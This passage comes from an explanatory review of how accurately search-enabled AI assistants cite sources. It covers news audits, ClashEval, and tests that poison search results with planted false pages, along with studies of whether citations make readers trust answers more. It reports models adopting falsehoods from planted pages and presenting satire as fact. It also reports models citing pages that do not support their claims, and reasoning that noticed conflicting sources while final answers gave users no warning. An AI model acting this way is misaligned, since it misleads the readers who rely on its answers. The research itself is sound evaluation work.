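- **Accuracy:** whether the facts were right and direct quotations matched their sources.
- **Sourcing:** whether the cited sources supported the claims. Missing sources and unverifiable statements about sources also counted against an answer.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether the answer made clear which was which.
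- **Editorialization:** whether the assistant added a point of view that wasn't in the broadcaster's material.
- **Context:** whether someone without expert knowledge would get a complete enough picture.

The most widely quoted result is that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. This figure covers more than factual errors. Significant accuracy problems, which EBU (2025) describes as including invented details and outdated information, affected 20% of answers. Sourcing problems affected 31% and missing context 14%, and some answers failed on several criteria.

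| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |

Gemini raised the overall figures considerably. Without it, the average would be about 34% for any significant issue and 18% for sourcing problems. Nearly all of Gemini's failing answers had a sourcing problem, so its 76% rate of significant issues doesn't show that it got more facts wrong than the others.

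One of Gemini's answers failed on several criteria. Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and Gemini presented remarks from a satirical radio segment as fact. Its link for the segment led to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. Even with a correct link, the answer would still have relied on satire.

The results depended heavily on which questions were asked. Excluding sourcing issues, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant issues, compared with 47% of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. The number of host countries was settled, but a death toll can rise for weeks, so a search can easily return an article that was right when it was published but is now out of date. A test with more breaking news would therefore have produced a higher overall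 rate of significant issues.

The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. Most of these ordinary news questions had answers, so a low refusal rate isn't a fault in itself. The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with the study lists both "over-confident tone" and refusing a legitimate question as errors. But a fifth of the answers had serious accuracy problems, so the assistants were not declining most of the questions they were likely to get wrong.

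Among the answers the BBC evaluated, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in its earlier study, from February 2025, to 37% in the later one. The products probably did improve, but the fall can't be credited to better models or better search alone, because the BBC also updated its method and switched to the free versions of the assistants between the rounds.

The 2025 figures appear to be the most recent. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cites them, and reports that 10% of people surveyed now use chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. The EBU also demanded enforceable accountability from AI companies. The broadcasters have a stake in these results, since they compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how the assistants use their work. Their journalists are well placed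 to spot distortions of their own reporting, but may judge them more severely than other people would.

### What audits can and can't measure

Laboratory tests usually reach a model through a programming interface, with settings chosen by the researchers, so they miss the vendor's default settings and any warnings the product shows customers. Lexis+ AI, for example, shows a citation without a link when it can't match the citation to the company's database. Westlaw's homepage warned of occasional inaccuracies, but its tool still gave the wrong holding in *Robers* without a caveat.

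Expert markers also catch errors that would be missed by only checking whether the cited source supports the answer. An answer can accurately report what a case decided and still be wrong because a later case overruled it, which the cited document would not show. This is partly why Magesh and colleagues marked every answer by hand. A fourth marker independently checked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original verdict on 85% of them.

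Marking answers by hand is slow, so audits are small. LexisNexis's terms of service also forbid automated queries, so the researchers had to paste in every question themselves. The vendor may have replaced the product by the time a careful audit appears.

Neither news audit tested the assistants without search, so neither can show whether search made them more accurate. Serious accuracy problems in 20% of answers could be better or worse than the rate without search. A model without search has no information about an earthquake that happened after its training, so it would probably give fewer correct answers. But it might also decline to answer more often, and then it could make fewer confident errors.

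Only the Stanford study tested a system without sources, and that system differed from the legal tools in other ways too. Auditors could run a controlled comparison on any product that lets users turn search off.

The Vals test is the only one that also graded people's work, so the news audits have no human baseline. In the BBC and EBU study, 81% of answers had at least a minor issue, but nobody applied the same five criteria to summaries written by journalists or to the conclusions readers would have reached after a few minutes with an ordinary search engine.

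## What happens when a source is wrong or contradicts the model?

Some of the errors in the news audits started with the source. Gemini, for example, mistook a satirical radio segment for news. Researchers test how models handle such material by giving them deliberately altered documents.

Sometimes the source is wrong and the model would have been right without it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, asked 14 models which animal first orbited the Earth. All answered Laika without tools, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey who never reached orbit, after the researchers rewrote the search results to name him.

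The source can also be right and the model wrong. GPT-4o answered 20 mg when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation without the reference document, which gave 30 mg. It corrected its answer when it received the document. A model that still answered 20 mg would be overriding a correct source.

Finally, two sources can disagree, as when a search returns both the official announcement of Jon Fosse's prize and the hoax page about Haruki Murakami. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), researchers call this an inter-context conflict, and they call it a context-memory conflict when a document disagrees with what the model learned in training.

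### ClashEval

The olanzapine question comes from *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), a test built from 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each question came with a document containing the answer. The researchers then made altered copies in which the answer was wrong by different amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names in three degrees, so that Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

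| Model | Adopted a false document's answer when its own was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

All six models erred far more often by trusting a bad document than by rejecting a good one. (The paper also prints a "context bias" of 30% for GPT-4o. That is half the figure above, apparently because it divides by both groups of questions.)

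Models adopted larger alterations less often. GPT-4o kept its own answer of 20 mg when the olanzapine document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but answered 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg. Models therefore offer some protection against absurd errors but much less against plausible ones, which readers are also less likely to notice.

Models were also less likely to follow a document when they were more confident in their own answer, but this is a weak defence against wrong documents. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that a model gave to the answer it produced without the document. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. A model that was 90% sure would therefore follow a document 4 to 18 points less often than one that was 50% sure.

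ClashEval can't show how much a model should rely on its documents, because that depends on how often they are wrong. As *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) points out, 89% of ClashEval's records contain an altered document, so a method can score well by always ignoring the documents. If a model can't tell correct documents from incorrect ones, it will be right as often as the documents are if it always follows them, and as often as it would be without them if it always ignores them. GPT-4o answered 47% of ClashEval's questions correctly without documents, so it would do better to follow them unless more than 53% were wrong. For a model that gets 95% right without documents, the limit is 5%. The same trade-off arises when developers train a model to suppress remembered facts.

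### Current models

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on models that did their own searches. For 418 questions from FreshQA, another model rewrote every search result relevant to the answer so that it supported a false one. In the most plausible version, the false answer was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz instead of the current chancellor.

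On average, the 14 models adopted the plausible false answer 68.0% of the time. On questions they had answered correctly without search, they still adopted it 56.4% of the time, with rates ranging from 21% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76% for GPT-5.4-nano. When the search results gave an absurd answer, such as "11" as the German chancellor, the models adopted it in 12.6% of cases.

Most of these were small or cheap models, so Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on some of the questions. Those four adopted about half of the plausible falsehoods. On questions they had answered correctly without search, they adopted 33% to 40%.

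These rates don't describe ordinary searching, because the models had no true page to find. A person who saw Albert II named in every result might also start to doubt that the answer was Laika. Deferring to the results is also sensible for facts that change, and the models did so more often on those, but that reason doesn't apply to a fixed fact such as which animal orbited first.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) paired each of 3,629 questions about news events with a true, a false and an uninformative passage. One prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they conflicted, to give the answer it believed. Another told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from the passage or abstain. The table shows the results for events before the models' training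 ended.

| Model | False answers adopted: own judgment → check, then use passage | Right answers from a true passage: own judgment → check, then use passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 84.2% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 77.4% → 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 82.9% → 65.0% |

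The checking prompt, though it sounds careful, made every model perform worse with both true and false passages. For example, one question asked which caucus the US representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021. Under the first prompt, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" with either passage. Under the checking prompt, it abstained when the passage was true and answered "Freedom First Caucus" when the passage was false.

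The harm seems to come from telling the models to give the passage priority, not from asking them to check it. On 902 questions about later events, a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check produced even more false answers than the checking prompt in all five models. The check was weak because it covered only relevance, consistency and completeness, and a well-written false passage can have all three. Lai and Huang also warned the models that the passage might be misleading and told them to prefer their own knowledge. This restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost to false passages under the checking prompt, and it barely changed accuracy with true passages. However, the prompts differ in several phrases, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any single instruction.

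Changing the prompt's wording doesn't help much when the model has no relevant knowledge of its own. GPT-5.1 adopted 92% of the false answers about events after its training ended, even when told to use its own judgment. People often search for such recent news, and the model's answer can then hardly be more accurate than the page it uses.

### When the model overrides a correct source

ClashEval found that models seldom reject a correct document in favour of a wrong memory, but memory can still interfere with how they read the document. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced real names in documents with invented ones and asked questions that required reasoning over the text. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced names rose towards half, then partly recovered when all the names were invented. The mixed documents made new claims about people and places the models recognized, which made them harder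 to reason about than documents with only invented names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the models affected.

A study from April 2026 reports that models disregard good evidence much more often than this. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, split 4,500 questions into about 35,000 "facets", small questions that each ask for one fact. Three older models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B, then answered every facet in three modes:

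1. **Strict:** the model uses only the retrieved passages, or replies that there is no answer.
2. **Soft:** the model may combine the passages with what it learned in training.
3. **Closed-book:** the model gets no passages.

Comparing the three answers is supposed to show where an error comes from. If the model fails closed-book but succeeds in strict mode, the passages helped. If it fails in strict mode but succeeds in one of the other two, Elchafei and colleagues label the evidence "overridden".

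| Label | Medical questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful: closed-book fails, strict succeeds | 38.1% | 37.6% |
| Overridden: strict fails, a freer mode succeeds | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Robust: all three succeed | 19.0% | 13.6% |
| Misaligned: passages on topic but not supporting the answer | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Failure: no relevant passage found | 7.0% | 5.8% |

The paper concludes that the main problem is models ignoring relevant evidence, not searches failing to find it. The "overridden" label doesn't establish this, because strict mode also fails when a passage is on the right subject but lacks the answer. In the paper's example, the question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game, later won the Heisman Trophy. The model gave no answer in strict mode but correctly named Billy Vessels in closed-book mode. The paper counts this as overriding, yet describes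 one of the retrieved passages as insufficient to fully support the answer. The model followed the strict prompt by not answering, and in closed-book mode it supplied from memory what the evidence lacked.

The "failure" labels are also doubtful, because they evidently depend on how each model responds as well as on what the search found. All three models used the same search system and the same facets, so the search should have failed equally often for each. But on the medical questions, the "failure" rate was 20.6% for Gemini and 0.1% for Llama.

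On hard HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o mini's answers scored 0.41 for word overlap with the reference answer in strict mode, 0.43 closed-book and 0.61 in soft mode. Forbidding a model to use its memory can therefore lower its score as much as taking away its documents. But in soft mode, passages could also displace correct answers. When asked about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" closed-book but answered "Bosnian" when given the passages.

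### When sources disagree

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested how models handle conflicting sources by inventing a small internet of 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some deliberately unreliable. Because its people, companies and court cases were fictional, models couldn't answer from their training data. For each of 587 questions, several articles supported the true answer. In half the runs, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search results.

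GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it could still search and read up to 100 times and the true articles were still available. The models rarely searched further when they found a contradiction, and they remained confident in their wrong answers.

Part of this drop may come from how the articles were written. No single true article contained a complete answer, but the researchers generated the false article specifically for the question's topic. GPT-5 may have relied on the false article because it was easier to use, not because it came first. Placing an equally direct true article elsewhere in the results would help separate the two explanations.

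In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues found that adding four related documents to the altered one reduced how often GPT-4o adopted the false answer from 58% to 38%. But when the original document was correct, the extra documents also reduced how often Claude Opus used that document's answer, from 90% to 78%.

Accurate pages can also mislead when they answer a slightly different question. For example, a search about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature might return a page about Annie Ernaux's 2022 prize. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, planted documents of this kind and found that search agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3.

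### Full Fact's test of circulating claims

Outside the laboratory, sources change while people are asking questions. In August 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a test of how chatbots' answers responded to such changes. From February, whenever its reporters were about to publish a fact check, they wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put the question to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 through the companies' programming interfaces, before and after the fact check appeared.

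In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. A single entry can cover several models, and Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from this count.

The fact checks often helped. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro had described a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, but corrected themselves afterwards. In other cases the right source was available but made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

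OpenAI replied that the programming interface doesn't reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience, and objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the test used "out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel", and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. X didn't respond. The objections about access are reasonable, but Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. By then the fact checks were online, so Google's result doesn't show what the website would have answered before they appeared.

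A later project, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, asked leading models 22 questions every day for ten weeks. On some of the more sensitive civic questions, such as those on voter ID, none of the models repeated the central falsehood, though several presented outdated information as current.

### False pages behind real links

One of the August errors came with citations. Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly replied that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concerns about Khan's policies. It cited fake news articles of a type that Full Fact often debunks.

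NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has measured how often chatbots repeat false claims in the news. The Decoder reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, as the leading chatbots gained live web search, their refusals fell from 31% of answers to none and their false answers rose from 18% to 35%. If the remaining answers were all correct, the error rate among questions the chatbots tried to answer also rose, from 26% to 35%. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, some of the pages the chatbots drew on came from Russian disinformation networks. The products changed in other ways during that year, so search may not account for the whole rise.

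More recent results are better. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested how AI tools handled false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

### Support by a source and support by a reliable source

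The fake articles about the King, like the hoax page about Murakami, could pass the AIS test. Gemini's citations of them could even be faithful, although the answer was false. Evaluators need to check separately whether a page supports a claim and whether the page is reliable.

Better citations can't make up for inaccurate sources. Suppose that 90% of the pages a system cites are right about the point in question, and that its citations support 80% of its claims. If the two are independent, 72% of its claims are supported by a page that is right. If every citation supported its claim, this would rise to 90%, and the other 10% of claims would match their sources but be false.

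Models don't yet judge the reliability of sources well. Yang and colleagues labelled false search results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X and told six models to consider the labels. The models adopted the false answer 72.4% of the time under the Wikipedia label and 71.1% under the X label. They still adopted it 70.3% of the time when the results were explicitly rated "low" reliability.

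Choosing good sources in advance helps more. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models judged claims using summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The best setup scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, up from 0.27 without the summaries. This is close to the best possible case, because a retrieved summary could contain the verdict. Full Fact's first round of questions shows that a reliable page about a new rumour may not exist yet.

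Defenders of citations can reply that a visible source at least lets someone trace the error. Full Fact could see where the story about the King came from because Gemini linked to it. If the model had made the same claim without retrieving anything, readers would have had no source to check. Errors in sources are also easier to fix than errors learned in training. A publisher can correct a page or a developer can block a site, and the next answer may improve the same day, whereas an error learned in training can last until the developer retrains the model.

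This is a good argument for showing sources, provided that the cited page is the one the model used. But readers can't tell from a link what the model had reason to doubt. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in 1,401 search runs that ended in the false answer. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 54% of the runs and the correct answer in 23%, but only one final answer included a warning to the user.

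## Do citations help readers notice errors?

A citation helps a reader catch an error only if the reader has some reason to open the cited page, and a fluent answer gives little reason to doubt it. Psychologists found long before chatbots existed that people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. Recent experiments have tested how explanations and citations affect readers' trust in a model's answers.

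### Ease of reading and perceived truth

In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some appeared in colours that stood out from the background, and others in colours that were harder to read. People judged the easily read statements true somewhat more often. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, so people mistake an easily read statement for a familiar one, and they tend to believe familiar statements.

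The best-replicated version of this effect uses repetition instead of colour. In 2010, Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies of repeated statements and found a medium-sized increase in how true people thought they were. The colour effect seems to depend more on the setting. In 2008, Jochim Hansen, Dechêne and Michaela Wänke found that it appeared when a statement was easier to read than the ones before it. Nearly all of a chatbot's answers are equally easy to read, so fluency might make people trust a chatbot over a clumsy human writer without affecting which of the chatbot's answers they trust.

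### Longer explanations

These experiments varied colour and repetition, not the quality of the writing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied something closer to ordinary chatbot use. In two experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and none had citations.

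Readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% right. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would look overconfident on such a test, even if their trust in chatbots was reasonable in daily life.

Steyvers and colleagues also calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was between 0.75 and 0.78 when the ratings were the models' internal probabilities, but about 0.6 for all three models when the ratings were readers' estimates. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

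The second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version.

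Readers gave much lower estimates when the model wrote "I am not sure" than when it wrote "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates for answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, the remaining estimates were more accurate.

But readers who know when to doubt an answer don't necessarily know the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose their own answers, and 82% of their choices matched the model's. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants had no specialist knowledge and nothing to check the answer against.

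### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources help readers notice errors. They asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the model.

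| What came with the answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but this benefit was smaller when the answer also had an explanation, as a chatbot's answer usually does. People accepted 76.9% of wrong answers that had both an explanation and links, only slightly fewer than the 78.2% they accepted with neither.

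The bare wrong answers were more persuasive than the bare right ones because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The right answers were therefore often surprising. People would probably accept wrong answers less often on easier questions.

Links alone were best for rejecting errors, but they aren't necessarily the best format overall. Participants rejected 8.7 percentage points more wrong answers with links alone than with explanations and links together, but also 6.5 points more right ones. If these rates stayed the same for a more accurate model, the two formats would do equally well when the model was right 57% of the time. Above that, readers would end up with more correct answers from explanations and links together.

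When the model was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links also raised people's confidence in their final answers, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some of the confident people had correctly rejected the model's answer. But when a wrong answer came with both an explanation and links, average confidence was 5.61, though only 23% of people's final answers were right.

Contradictions within an explanation can also help readers notice an error. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Because Kim and colleagues didn't add the contradictions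 themselves, the difference may be partly due to the three questions involved.

### How often people open the sources

When participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment had links available, they opened at least one 26% of the time. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

| | Opened a link | Had links, opened none | Had no links |
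|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 81.7% | 74.8% | 72.7% |
| Model wrong | 37.0% | 24.2% | 19.5% |

People who opened a link did better, especially when the model was wrong. But they chose to open it and may have been more careful or already suspicious, so the table may overstate how much clicking would help everyone else. People also spent longer on a question when they opened a link, an average of 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

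When the model was wrong, 63% of the people who opened a link still gave the wrong answer, even though the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. These readers may have missed the relevant passage or trusted the model over the page.

The links probably also helped some people who never opened them. When the model was wrong, providing links raised the share of right final answers from 19.5% to about 27.5%. People opened links in only a quarter of these cases. For clicking to explain the whole gain, it would have had to raise accuracy in that quarter from 5% to 37%, which seems implausible. Kim and colleagues suggest that links may lead people to think more slowly and carefully.

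How often people check sources also depends on the setting. In a preliminary study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud to the researchers, and the rate of opening sources was 64%. Being observed may have made them more diligent. In the larger online experiment, participants received a fixed payment, so they had little to lose from a wrong answer. Someone checking a drug dose would have a much stronger reason to open the sources.

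Some interview participants also misunderstood citations, taking a source as evidence of how ChatGPT had arrived at its answer. They assumed citation faithfulness, but a system can attach a source after writing the answer. A reader who assumes the model consulted the linked page might see less need to open it.

### Citations that don't support the answer

Kim and colleagues used good sources, and they warn that bad ones could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Audits of real systems have found that many citations don't support the claims they're attached to. Two other studies tested how people respond to irrelevant citations, but neither measured whether people believed false answers.

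In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations, and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. In the "valid" condition, software searched Google for pages matching the finished answer and cited the top results. In the "random" condition, the citations came from other participants' questions.

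Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, so random citations raised it by only about 0.13 points over no citations.

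The paper's abstract reports that citations significantly increased trust even when they were random, but the gain from random citations was only 0.13, about the size of the sampling error. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent. People who give one high rating tend to give others, so the true uncertainty is larger than the paper reports, even for the benefit of valid citations.

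Participants rarely checked the citations. They hovered over a citation number, which displayed the web address, for 193 of 1,976 answers (10%). The study didn't count opening the page as part of a check. Participants who checked random citations gave those answers an average rating of 7.55, no higher than answers without citations. Even a glance at the address may therefore be enough to stop an obviously irrelevant link from raising an answer's rating. But Ding and colleagues found no drop in trust in the chatbot's next few answers, so discovering a bad citation didn't seem to make people warier.

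Irrelevant citations did better in a much larger study of people's preferences. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous search models and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then estimated how each feature of an answer related to its chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βx))

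Here s_A and s_B are the overall strengths of the two models, x is the normalized difference between their answers on some feature, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. If the models are equally strong and x is 1, a β of zero gives A a 50% chance of winning.

| Feature of the answer | β | Chance of winning when x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
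| Citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claims | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are only correlations, so people may have preferred something else about the heavily cited answers, such as broader coverage. The last two rows also rest on only about 800 conversations, and a language model judged whether each page supported its claim. Still, if users routinely checked citations and penalized bad ones, irrelevant citations should correlate with winning much less strongly than supporting ones.

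Users also tended to prefer answers citing technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to dislike those citing Wikipedia. This doesn't necessarily mean they judged sources badly, since Wikipedia articles are often long and general, and one rejected answer cited Wikipedia for sports news when a news outlet had fresher information.

The two studies' results may differ because their bad citations had different flaws. Ding and colleagues' random links came from someone else's question, so a reader could spot the mismatch from the web address. In Search Arena, a cited page could be on the right subject without supporting the claim, and a user would have to read the page to find out. Audits suggest that this second flaw is far more common in current systems. Participants also made different kinds of judgments in the two studies. Search Arena users chose between two answers, and they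 could prefer one without believing either.

### The KPMG report

Published reports can contain the same kinds of errors. In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents, with 45 citations for its case studies. In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that many of the claims were false, in an article that Swissinfo republished as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and faulty citations, had uncovered the problems in an investigation.

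GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of KPMG's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 probably referred to real sources but had altered titles or other incorrect details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also compared the 33 traceable sources with KPMG's claims, though it didn't try to verify every claim in full.

| GPTZero's verdict | Five accurate citations | 28 flawed citations |
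|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 1 | 11 |
| Partly supports it | 2 | 5 |
| Doesn't support it | 2 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, so checking whether the references were accurate would have been a poor way to find the false claims. For example, KPMG claimed that the Swiss bank UBS used AI agents across investment advice, risk management and compliance, and cited a real article about UBS and Microsoft by its correct title. GPTZero found that the article didn't describe such agents, and UBS told the Financial Times that the claim was "factually incorrect".

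Other errors were easier to spot with the source open. One citation for AI agents led to a page about a Dutch telecoms company whose "agents" were human employees. Another, for a claim about NHS Greater Manchester using agents to triage patients, led to an announcement about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer.

Swiss Federal Railways called KPMG's claim about its services "not accurate", and Transport for London called another "misleading". KPMG removed the report from websites while it investigated. According to Swissinfo, a spokesman told the Financial Times that the firm expects staff to follow its AI guidelines, which include human checks of content and sources. GPTZero concluded that AI produced the citations, which is plausible given the pattern of errors, but the conclusion relies partly on GPTZero's own detector.

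The citations eventually helped people find the errors, but only after trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated material from the report. GPTZero also found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. A similar case had ended sooner in Australia, where Deloitte agreed to a partial refund for a government report after a university researcher noticed invented references, according to Fortune (2025). In both cases, the citations helped other readers because someone with the time and expertise checked them.

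### Errors made and errors believed

Adding sources can reduce the number of errors in a model's answers, and it can also change how many of the remaining errors readers believe. The number of errors believed depends on both:

errors believed = answers read × share that are wrong × share of wrong answers believed

The first number can fall while the second rises. Suppose people read 1,000 answers without citations, then 1,000 from a new system that searches and cites its sources. The new system makes fewer mistakes, but readers trust it much more and can't tell which answers are wrong.

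| | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 150 |
| Share of answers believed, right or wrong | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong answers believed | 100 | 120 |
| Right answers believed | 400 | 680 |

The system makes 25% fewer errors, but readers believe 20% more false answers because they are 60% more likely to believe an answer. They also believe 280 more true answers, so most people would still prefer the new system. It could be worse where one false belief does great harm, as with a drug dose or a legal deadline. The number of false answers believed would rise further if greater trust led people to ask more questions or stop checking elsewhere.

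If adding links reduces a system's errors, readers can still end up believing more errors overall only if they were fairly sceptical to begin with. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people already accepted 82.8% of wrong answers that had an explanation but no links. Even if links had raised this to 100%, people would have believed fewer errors overall if the system made at least 18% fewer. In OpenAI's tests, search reduced errors in biographies by far more than that. Good links also lowered acceptance of wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so people would have seen fewer errors and believed a smaller share of them.

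Citations may mislead expert readers more. In the 2026 study, the 46 physicians who rated a model's sources followed 8% of its wrong advice when they thought the sources gave it no support, and 65% when they thought the sources gave it some. If sources caused that whole difference, which is doubtful, the model would have to make about 88% fewer errors to keep physicians from following more wrong advice than they would without sources.

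The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. Search can remove most bad references while barely reducing the number of real papers cited for claims they don't support, as it did for GPT-5.2-thinking in HalluHard. Those citations take longer to check. Readers could therefore believe a larger share of the remaining errors even if their general trust in the model stayed the same.

None of these experiments measured both the errors in a working system's answers and the false statements people believed after reading them. Kim and colleagues fixed the error rate at 50%, Ding and colleagues didn't mark the answers as right or wrong, and Search Arena recorded preferences. A direct test would randomly assign people to use the same model with or without search, and with or without visible citations, then compare the two.

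## Which methods make sourced answers more reliable?

Readers rarely open cited pages, so developers have to prevent or flag most errors before readers see an answer. In 2026 researchers tested changing what training rewards, matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence, adjusting when a system searches, weakening the model's memory for facts, and checking drafts. Some methods cut confident errors by half or more, but often because the system answered fewer questions.

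### Rewards that penalise confident errors

*TruthRL* (2025) gives a model 1 point in training for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 50%. A wrong answer loses one point whether the model was 30% or 90% confident, and declining scores 0 whether the question is hopeless or easy.

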